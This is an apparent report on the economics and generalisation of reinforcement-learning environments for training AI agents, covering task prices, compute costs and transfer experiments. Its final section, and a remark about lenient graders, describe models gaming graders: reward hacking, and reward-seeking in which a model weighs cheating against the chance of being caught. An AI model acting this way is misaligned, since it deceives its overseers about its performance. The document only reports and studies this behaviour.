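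In Sequoia Capital's mid-2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 office tasks with about $500,000 of compute. That is about $280 per task for one run, which is well inside Greenblatt's range and more than half of the $480 that Erdil and colleagues predicted for a flagship model. A flagship would probably cost more per token than GLM 4.7, so $480 looks reasonable for difficult tasks but too high as an average over everything a company trains on.

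### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil and colleagues used the compute figure to argue about what companies should pay for tasks. A company with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones, which will be less varied and give a weaker signal. They argued that data and compute are complements, meaning each is worth little without enough of the other, and compared spending $2,400 of compute on a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected companies to move away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and towards full-time experts who spend months learning to build good tasks in one field.

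Mechanize, the company that the three founded, sells environments, and both of their posts end by advertising for engineers to build them. It gains if AI companies believe they should pay thousands of dollars per task. The argument can still be right, especially when compute per task is expensive. With $2,400 of compute per task, paying $500 for the task instead of $100 raises the total cost from $2,500 to $2,900, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 16% more from it. With $280 of compute, the total roughly doubles, so the model would have to learn about twice as much. With $10 of compute, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, it would have to learn nearly five times as much.

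Chen and colleagues found that unsuitable tasks can waste a lot of compute. When they trained GLM-5 on a set of coding tasks, an average of 55% of the problems were so easy that every rollout passed, which teaches the model nothing. Partly for this reason, the chips that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting. However, these tasks were too easy for GLM-5 in particular, and an expensive task can also be too easy. A company can also test a task before committing to it. Four trial rollouts at $7.50 each cost $30, a small part of $2,400, and would reveal many tasks that are much too easy.

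Trial rollouts can miss loopholes in a grader, though, and finding those loopholes takes skilled work. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest where graders are hard to write, as in law or finance, and weaker for software, where developers can automate much of the work. Foody similarly says that a model can't reliably write the grading criteria for work at the limit of its ability, because it might get half of them wrong. He allows exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on tasks that a stronger one has written.

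### What companies pay

The people Barber and Denain interviewed at the start of 2026 mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, which could explain much of the tenfold range. A task that sells for $400 to each of several customers might cost $2,000 for one customer to buy exclusively.

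The software in which the tasks take place costs extra. Kourabi and Patel report that an imitation of a website costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them and reuses them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a close copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. If an environment supports 300 tasks, the website adds about $67 per task and the copy of Slack adds about $1,000. A company that buys the more expensive copy therefore has a strong reason to write many tasks for it.

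In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year companies would spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. The best evidence is Foody's talk, although he sells such tasks. He said a customer might pay $2,000 for a legal task, for example, and that prices for all of Mercor's tasks range from $50 to $10,000. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin.

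He also said that some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $1.2 billion a year. But his host at Sequoia Capital said Mercor's total revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, so if even two customers buy that many, the average price must be below $1,700. The prediction was partly right, since tasks at $2,000 and above are now an ordinary product in expert fields. But they had not become the typical task by mid-2026, and the largest customers were buying large quantities as well as paying for quality.

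### Total spending

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, puts Anthropic's spending at only tens of millions a year as of January and expects it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. In May 2026, Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reported secondhand that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than $10 million on some single environments and hundreds of millions a year in total. The investor Zhan wrote in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that leading companies are "budgeting billions".

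Some of these figures are plans and others are spending, and most come from people who sell environments or invest in the companies that do. An estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest buyers seems safe for the first half of 2026. A billion or more for the full year is plausible, since the same host says Mercor's revenue doubled in about four months, though that revenue also comes from selling other kinds of data and hiring out experts.

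Chinese companies buy less and build more themselves. Researchers there told Interconnects that the data they could buy was rather poor, and they spend a lot of their own time making environments. Yet EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (November 2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate doesn't separate environments from other data.

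Compute still costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the year before. That figure includes pretraining and experiments as well as reinforcement learning. Greenblatt expected companies to keep spending about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they already have a large industrial process for buying compute and can't expand the production of good environments as quickly.

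A company could probably afford the practice that Barnett and colleagues had in mind. Redwood Research points out that $1 billion would buy ten million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. The 6,000 years in Barnett and colleagues' calculation come to 50 million hours of tasks. If making a task takes an expert as long as doing it, the tasks would cost $7.5 billion at Foody's $150 an hour, and a company could spread this over several generations of models. Generating tasks automatically would make them cheaper.

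Skilled labour is scarcer. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would need five years to produce 50 million hours of tasks, even if they worked for a single customer. Foody expects companies to move towards tasks that take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At 1,000 hours each, 50 million hours is only 50,000 tasks, about as many as he says some customers might buy in a month. They could not cover nearly as many different situations as 600 million short problems.

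## Why training on many tasks might produce general ability

The number of tasks a company can afford matters less if practice on one task also makes a model better at others. This is usually expected because memorising becomes inefficient as the number of tasks grows. A model trained on a hundred tasks can raise its score by learning a separate solution to each one. With a million varied tasks, separate solutions take up much more of the model's capacity, and each earns reward on only one task. Reading the error message before editing a file earns reward on thousands of tasks, as does checking the totals before handing in a spreadsheet. Thousands of updates therefore push the weights towards these habits, while updates that favour one particular file name rarely accumulate.

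The same reasoning applies to bad habits, so variety can't make up for bad graders. If a tenth of all graders accept totals that the model typed in by hand, then typing in totals is also a reusable procedure, and varied training will reinforce it.

### How many levels it takes to stop memorising

Researchers measured the change from memorising to generalising in video games, well before language models could act as agents. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate any number of levels. They trained agents, which here are small neural networks that choose the character's moves, on sets of different sizes. Every agent got the same total amount of practice and then played levels it had never seen. These are the results for the better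 of two network designs:

| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels, but it failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between training and new levels had nearly closed. The number of levels needed depends on the learner and the game. The weaker network solved only 78.4% of new levels after training on 4,000, and in a maze game the gap closed only between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

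In a harder version of CoinRun, training on more levels also raised the agent's score on the training levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with about 410,000. Cobbe and colleagues think that a larger set gives the agent more chances to learn skills on easy levels that it can use on hard ones. If so, variety speeds up learning and also discourages memorisation.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on 16 games, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in an ordinary arcade game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores suggested good progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

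Each agent in these experiments played only one game, so the results cover new levels of that game but not new games. For an AI company, this is like showing that a model trained on thousands of workbooks can handle another workbook in the same spreadsheet program.

### Skills, learning within a session, and coverage

Suppose a company trains a model on 5,000 office environments and then gives it an accounting program it has never used. The training could help in three ways, with very different consequences.

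Training a model on many programs could help it use a new one in three ways. The model may have learned shared skills, such as exploring menus, reading help pages and undoing mistakes, in which case it will do better than before on its first attempt. Or it may have become better at in-context learning. Its first attempt might still be poor, but it would improve during the session as it found out how the program behaves, with no change to its weights. Finally, the model may do well only because the new program resembles one it has practised on, in which case it will do badly at anything peculiar to the new one.

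If training improves a model only on the kinds of work it covers, a company has to keep buying tasks for every new kind. Skills shared across kinds of work would lower that cost, and in-context learning could remove most of it.

### What agents learned from very varied games

DeepMind tested for skills shared across games by varying the rules as well as the levels. Goals in its 3D world, XLand, consist of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and players may have conflicting goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 700,000 games and tested them on others, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved. Meeting the goal for a single moment was enough to earn reward, so this was a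 weak test, but the agent had never practised any of these games.

Some of the agent's behaviour looked like a reusable procedure. When it had to arrange three cubes in a particular way, it shuffled them and checked the result for most of a minute, then stopped when it found an arrangement that worked. In a world without ramps, a situation that never occurred in training, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then fixed the slab in place and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not have been looking for a ramp. It may just have had a habit of moving objects around when it was stuck. Such a habit is still useful in many situations, but it falls well short of understanding the problem.

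The agent also failed in ways that reflected its training. No training world contained a pit without an exit, and when a test world had one, the agent walked in and got trapped.

Broad practice also made later learning faster. On selected handmade tasks, agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes earned about 9% of the highest conceivable reward. The general agent earned 39% with no extra training and 77% after 30 more minutes of training.

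DeepMind's next agent, AdA, is the best early evidence that varied training can produce in-context learning. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent often couldn't see these rules, so it had to experiment. It got several trials at each task and kept its memory between them, while its weights stayed fixed.

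On a test set of 1,000 new tasks, AdA improved with further trials on more than 80%. On 30 handmade tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents of the same size trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. AdA still failed a task that required using one object to move another, which people managed to do and which XLand tasks very rarely required.

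AdA needed several things besides variety. A network without an attention mechanism, which lets a model look back at particular past moments, failed to adapt. Agents that practised on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents whose tasks stayed near the limit of their ability. In the earlier XLand work, turning off this kind of selection lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%. The training also rewarded adaptation directly, because an agent that remembered what it learned in the first trial scored higher in later ones. Agents trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while those trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer.

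In GRPO training of language models, every rollout starts afresh, so the model isn't rewarded for remembering what went wrong in its previous attempt. Long tasks could still teach it to learn within a session, but only if it has to discover something along the way. Training on a thousand environments whose instructions explain everything might improve skills the tasks share but do little for in-context learning.

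*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on random tasks could give agents a good starting point for harder ones. The agents trained on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, all with the same goal of making a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. They were then tested on 74 handmade levels. Without practising on these levels, they solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones. Progress on the largest levels was slow and uneven, possibly because more of the complicated random puzzles were impossible.

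Training on a particular level usually worked better when it started from the general agent than when it started from scratch. In one level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never succeeded in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little more training made it reliable. Broad practice can therefore help an agent learn a task that it could not learn by practising that task alone. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional and happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

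All these experiments kept the same controls and laws of physics between training and testing. The results support the claim that training on varied tasks produces shared skills and in-context learning within a broad family of tasks. But they are a poor guide to how many environments a language model would need, because these agents began with random weights, and a language model has already been trained on text about spreadsheets, error messages and experiments.

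### Whether the right environments are rare

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence, or only rare ones. He called the first view the "easy paths hypothesis" and the second the "hard paths hypothesis". In a suitable environment, a generally intelligent agent must do much better than a narrow specialist, and a series of small improvements must lead from the specialist to the general agent.

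The history of AI gives some support to the pessimistic view. Chess, Go and StarCraft all seemed to require general intelligence, but for each game researchers built a program that could do nothing else. Training on many tasks may not solve this problem, because a large model could learn a separate set of narrow skills for each one. Human evolution shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but not that such environments are common, because only creatures that evolved in one could ask the question. Ngo imagined giving other animals as many neurons as people have, without added weight or energy use, and expected that most species still wouldn't discover scientific laws in a hundred million years. Solitary animals, for example, have little use for language, and animals without hands have little use for complex tools.

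Ngo accepted that GPT-3's broad abilities were evidence for the optimistic view. Web text may therefore be an unusually good training environment, and Amodei's case for reinforcement learning depends on whether a large collection of graded tasks can be one too.

### Amodei's analogy with GPT-2

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still believes the hypothesis he set out in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter very little and that progress depends on about seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at large scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective and earning reward for reaching a goal is another, so Amodei thinks the hypothesis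 applies to reinforcement learning too.

Amodei's evidence that breadth matters is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, which he remembers as fan fiction, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages linked on Reddit, and it began to generalise. When Amodei gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, doing a rough version of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change, as companies move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

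The analogy is somewhat persuasive because language models, unlike the game agents, handle every task in the same medium. An accounting program and a software repair are both presented to the model as text or images, and it responds by writing tokens, so what it learns in one can easily affect the other. But the two models differed in size as well as breadth, with GPT-2 more than ten times larger.

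Reinforcement learning also gets its breadth from a different source than pretraining does. The web already had pages on subjects that nobody at OpenAI would have thought to request, whereas an environment contains only the difficulties its makers thought of. The pit without an exit is a small example of what they can leave out. A collection of environments could contain far more tasks than XLand and still have systematic gaps if its makers all copied the same popular office programs.

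Rollouts also usually provide less feedback per token than text does. A text of 100,000 tokens gives a model 100,000 predictions to correct, while a rollout of the same length usually gets one score. At a pass rate of 2%, a pass-or-fail score carries about 0.14 bits on average, compared with one bit for a coin toss. A group of 64 such rollouts contains 6.4 million tokens and supplies about nine bits.

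Eric Jang's blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) accepts that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever model design, but argues that reinforcement learning is bad at absorbing such data. Supervised learning can copy a correct action directly. Reinforcement learning has to estimate from trial and error which actions were good, and Jang's self-described "hand-wavy" estimate is that matching one supervised update takes more rollouts in proportion to

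H(starting situations) × H(actions)

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied something is. If this is roughly right, greater variety has a price in reinforcement learning, because every update needs more rollouts to average out the noise.

Pretraining probably reduces this requirement a good deal. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few sensible actions at each step, which makes the second factor small. A few bits may be enough to select a skill the model already has, but they aren't enough to teach it a large body of new facts. The analogy with GPT-2 is therefore more convincing for habits such as checking and recovering from errors than for specialised knowledge that the model didn't get from text.

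### The objection that a real learner would not need this

In the same interview, Patel raised a deeper objection with Amodei. He based it on the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though he wasn't sure Sutton would put it this way. According to the objection, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser. If companies have to build in these skills one by one, on this view, they are probably scaling the wrong thing. Amodei, however, considers his own hypothesis basically the same as the one in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson".

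Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes rehearsing office software in advance pointless, or they won't, which means AGI is not close. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present effort to the expert systems of earlier decades, except that companies now pay experts for worked examples and environments instead of rules written as code. Millidge takes the need for so much expert effort as a sign that models still lack what he calls the "critical core of learning".

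Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work out how to make AI learn efficiently. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem, and he pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make consultants' slides. This reply also differs from Amodei's bet, because it only requires models to become good at research.

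The other, economic reply is that a company pays for training only once. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. His example is a biologist who examines slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said a company could easily train a model for this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each worker has a hundred such tasks a day, so building a training process for every task would cost more than it saved.

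Amodei responds that the aim is for models to generalise, as in pretraining, where nobody tries to show a model every possible combination of words. He accepts that models need much more data than people do and calls this a puzzle, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. A language model starts with random weights, so on this view the extra data makes up for the evolved brain that people inherit. He therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does over a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

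AdA shows on a small scale that training on many tasks can produce the ability to learn new ones quickly. It learned new games within minutes, but only after 100 billion steps of training, which is at least a century of play. Judging it by its slow training would have missed how quickly it could learn afterwards. Patel's dilemma therefore leaves out the possibility that models acquire the ability to learn on the job by practicing in environments. In that case, the practice would be useful even if the finished model never needed to rehearse another program.

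This defence works only if companies train for in-context learning, and their purchases suggest mixed motives. Buying hundreds of imitation websites and close copies of Slack makes sense for a company that wants to sell help with the real products. A company that mainly wanted in-context learning would get more from strange programs with undocumented rules, like the hidden rules in AdA's games. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic's aims, and training on common work helps to pay for everything else, so the purchases don't show that the companies have given up on generalisation.

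Amodei also thinks in-context learning could achieve a lot without any new method of learning on the job. A million tokens is about as much as a person could read in days or weeks, and a coding model can read an unfamiliar codebase at the start of a session instead of spending months getting to know it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because most of what programmers need to know is written down in the code. The biologist's skill could be a fairer test, because a laboratory could put a few dozen of its labelled slides into a model's context and see whether it learned to recognise macrophages in slides prepared the same way.

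## What experiments show about transfer to new tasks

Researchers can test whether practice generalises by training a model on some tasks and scoring it on others it has not practised. The result depends heavily on how different the new tasks are. A model trained to make pivot tables in an imitation of Excel could then be tested on a harder table in the same program, a different program, the same work through unfamiliar tools, or work in another field. In experiments, small language models transfer their training well to harder tasks in the same environment, but poorly to new environments unless the training was varied.

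Zhang and colleagues define adding an environment as changing the rules the agent faces, not just adding tasks or rollouts. They propose measuring how different two environments are by trying the same set of strategies in both and taking the largest difference in what the agent observes. They argue that only variety in the rules will make agents adaptable, but theirs is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from other people's experiments.

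### Harder tasks in the same environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting Minecraft items (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). In each environment, they sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how well the larger model did before training, then trained on one group and tested on both.

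Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Training it on hard tasks raised the score to 81.4, so training on easy tasks achieved 94% of the gain from training on hard ones. The share was about the same for household chores and the grid world, but lower for crafting (76%) and search questions (64%).

Much of this improvement probably came from learning how the environment works, and a model can learn that almost as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. In the grid world, for example, the 3B model went from 10.8 turns per task to 4.2 after training on easy tasks.

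The pattern is different for programming puzzles, which have hardly any interface to learn. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,036 puzzles of a single difficulty. Easy puzzles gave quick early gains, but the model trained on medium puzzles did better on medium and hard test problems. When they trained on mostly easy puzzles, the score on easy test problems rose while the score on medium ones fell.

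In another experiment, a larger model wrote 1,012 chains of puzzles to lead a smaller model from easy problems to hard ones. Each chain had an easy, a medium and a hard puzzle based on the same idea. Training on the chains helped the smaller model solve more of the medium and hard puzzles in the training set, but its scores on outside benchmarks barely changed. A model can therefore learn to solve easy tasks, and even harder versions of them, without getting much better at difficult problems in general.

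### A new environment

Xi and colleagues also tested each trained model in the four environments it had not practised in. These are the scores for the 7B model, with one row for each training environment:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
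| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in untrained environments rose and 12 fell.

The largest gain came from practice on search questions, which raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18.5 points. This makes sense because the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box before training, and afterwards it searched for the key details. But practice at shopping raised the score on search questions by only 2.1 points.

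Training in BabyAI caused the largest loss, cutting the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3, and this loss is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which none of the other environments provides. They may be right, but the same training raised the 3B model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4. The effect of training in one environment on performance in another can evidently change direction with model size, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single result in the table.

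These models also trained in only one environment each, whereas AI companies train theirs in many. Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in two environments in a row, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept what it had learned in the first environment. After training on shopping and then crafting, it scored 82.5 at crafting, slightly better than with crafting training alone, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, although the model forgot more of its skill at household chores and search questions.

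Interference was worse in environments the model had never practised in. A model trained on crafting scored 38.3 at shopping, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order of training also mattered: training in BabyAI and then on search questions (SearchQA) led to scores 15.6 points higher at crafting and 10 points higher at household chores than the reverse order did. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works better as a first stage because it gives detailed feedback, whereas SearchQA is strict and gives little.

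A company that trains on a mixture of thousands of environments doesn't have to choose an order for all of them, but one kind of task can still crowd out another. Sancaktar and colleagues found that when they mixed puzzles of different difficulties evenly, the easy ones dominated training. Starting with medium puzzles and then moving to easier ones gave better results on medium test problems.

Xi and colleagues trained on all five environments and had no new one to test on, so their experiments can't show whether practice in five environments would help in a sixth.

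### How much each added environment is worth

Other researchers have varied the number of environments and kept some back for testing. In *RLVE* (2025), four models were trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments under the same set-up and tested on problems from 50 others. Every model did better with more training environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports the same trend on a test of tool use for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75, which *EnvFactory* interprets as diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would probably have helped more even if every environment were equally valuable.

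*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive comparison. It covers 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and field, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and fields that include mathematics with a programming tool, software repair, web browsing and app use. The experiments that varied the number of environments or tasks all used the same amount of practice: 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight rollouts on each, and 1,000 model updates.

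They turned the success rate p on the test tasks into a loss, L = −log p, and fitted this formula:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts per task, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger exponent α means the rest of the loss shrinks faster as D grows. For the 8B model on mathematics, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts per task. The order was the same in all 21 settings.

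An extra environment can be a new world, such as another repository, app or website, or a variant of an old one with different tools or rules. He and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of software-repair environments at 64. With 64 variants of a single repository, the trained model solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen. With eight variants of each of eight repositories, it solved 26.1%, for the same compute. The table gives the exponents they estimated where they could make this separation, and what each implies for a doubling:

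| What training adds | α | Cut in removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools or rules in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| More rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

This supports only part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. Adding new worlds did help most. But changing the tools or rules within one world, which comes close to meeting their definition, helped only about as much as adding more tasks. Adding a new repository helped more, even though a model may work on it with the same commands as before.

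The benefit of adding tasks also depends on the number of environments. With few environments, adding tasks did almost nothing. If this holds for office work, a company that already has hundreds of tasks for its imitation spreadsheet program should build another imitation program before it writes thousands more spreadsheet tasks.

The benefit of adding environments also shrinks quickly in absolute terms. With 256 environments and about 10,000 tasks, doubling either number changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. This agrees with the *Agent-World* experiment, where most of the gain came from the first 500 environments.

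He and colleagues used their formula to divide a fixed compute budget among environments, tasks, rollouts and model size, and tested the resulting allocation on a 14B model. The model reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for a run that used nearly the whole budget for extra rollouts. With the formula's allocation, reaching 42.9% would have taken only about 60% of the compute.

Their advice on whether to buy environments or tasks depends on prices. They paid about $4.10 to generate an environment and $0.18 to generate a task, and new environments remained the better purchase until one cost roughly $40, or about 220 times as much as a task. Commercial prices are thousands of times higher, but the ratio between environment and task prices is not so different. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a $20,000 imitation of a website costs as much as 10 to 100 tasks, while a $300,000 copy of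 Slack costs as much as 150 to 1,500. If the limit of 220 carried over, the website would be worth buying, but the copy of Slack often would not. This very rough extrapolation suggests that a model may learn more from many modest imitations than from a few perfect ones, provided that the modest ones work properly.

All of these tests were in the same field the model was trained in. The software repair tests and one of the app benchmarks used worlds the model had never seen, while the web browsing tests used new tasks on familiar sites. The mathematics experiments used many variants of a single world, a programming tool, so their exponent of 0.41 does not measure transfer to new worlds.

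### A new tool interface

An agent works through a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results of its actions and controls how much of the history it can still see. Two harnesses can present the same folder of files differently, so a model trained with only one may have learned that harness's conventions along with the task.

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the harness. They made three versions of each of five components, including the tools and the instructions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They used 18 of these for training, chosen so that any two versions of different components appeared together equally often. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 13,500 general computer tasks.

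For testing, they used new tasks from three benchmarks, which cover research, coding, scheduling and professional work with files. The models attempted them through 18 other harnesses from the same set and through Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which no model had used in training. The table shows average scores over the three benchmarks for models trained with GRPO:

| Model and test harness | Before training | Trained on one harness | Trained on 18 |
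|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, new combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B, Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 30B, new combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| 30B, Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

Claude Code is the more demanding test, because the 18 other harnesses only recombine components the model had already seen in training. Training with a single harness raised the 4B model's score with Claude Code by 4 points, and training with 18 raised it by nearly 13. On the hardest benchmark, JobBench-Easy, single-harness training slightly lowered the score with Claude Code, from 6.8 to 5.8, while training with 18 harnesses raised it to 14.8. But when Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model with Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, its average score with Claude Code was only about 2.5 points higher with 18 training harnesses than with one.

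The result is encouraging for AI companies because a new harness is cheap. Bai and colleagues wrote no extra tasks and used the same number of training steps. Part of what looks like a lack of general skill may only be unfamiliarity with the harness, which companies can correct without commissioning more work from experts.

Varying the interface helped a lot in this study, while He and colleagues found that it helped no more than adding tasks. This may be because Bai and colleagues tested their models on new interfaces, while He and colleagues tested theirs on new worlds. Training variety seems to help most with the kinds of differences it contains. If that is generally true, companies need to know how future work will differ from the training, not just how many environments they have.

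### A new field of work

Sancaktar and colleagues trained models only on programming problems and tested them on both programming and mathematics. They first increased the number of real problems from programming contests. With 25,000 problems, the 8B Qwen3 model improved for a while and then levelled off. With 81,000, it also levelled off early, and the extra problems brought no proportional gain.

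A larger open model then generated problems in four environments. In the first, the task is to write a function that reproduces given inputs and outputs. In the second, it is to find an input that makes a given function produce a given output. In the third, it is to predict a function's output, and in the fourth, to find an input that makes a test fail.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared training a Qwen3 model on 20,000 generated problems from the function-writing environment with training it on 5,000 from each of the four environments. The model trained on the mixture did better at mathematics than the one trained only on function-writing. On programming, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten. It also avoided the excessive focus on easy problems that lowered the other model's score on medium ones.

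The mixture had the same advantages over the 25,000 real contest problems. Llama 3.1, an 8B model from Meta, also did better at mathematics after training on the 20,000 mixed problems than on the 25,000 real ones. This comparison is less informative than comparing one environment with four, because it changes the source of the problems as well as their variety.

Training only on predicting the outputs of functions might have improved the mathematics scores as much as the mixture did, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Predicting an output requires working through a calculation step by step, which is more like solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is. To rule out this explanation, someone would have to train separately on 20,000 problems from each of the four environments.

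Transfer to mathematics also depended on the model. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 generated function-writing problems to the real ones, mathematics scores rose for Llama 3.1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but stayed about the same or fell slightly for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Even at its best, this transfer is between two fields with short problems and exact answers. It gives some reason to expect that a model trained on accounting would improve at tax calculations, but very little reason to expect that it would give better legal advice.

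### Learning to please the grader

Training can also spread unwanted habits. Every environment has a grader, so one strategy that works in all of them is to figure out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that notices it could cheat on a test, but decides not to because the grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. A game-playing program that steers its boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

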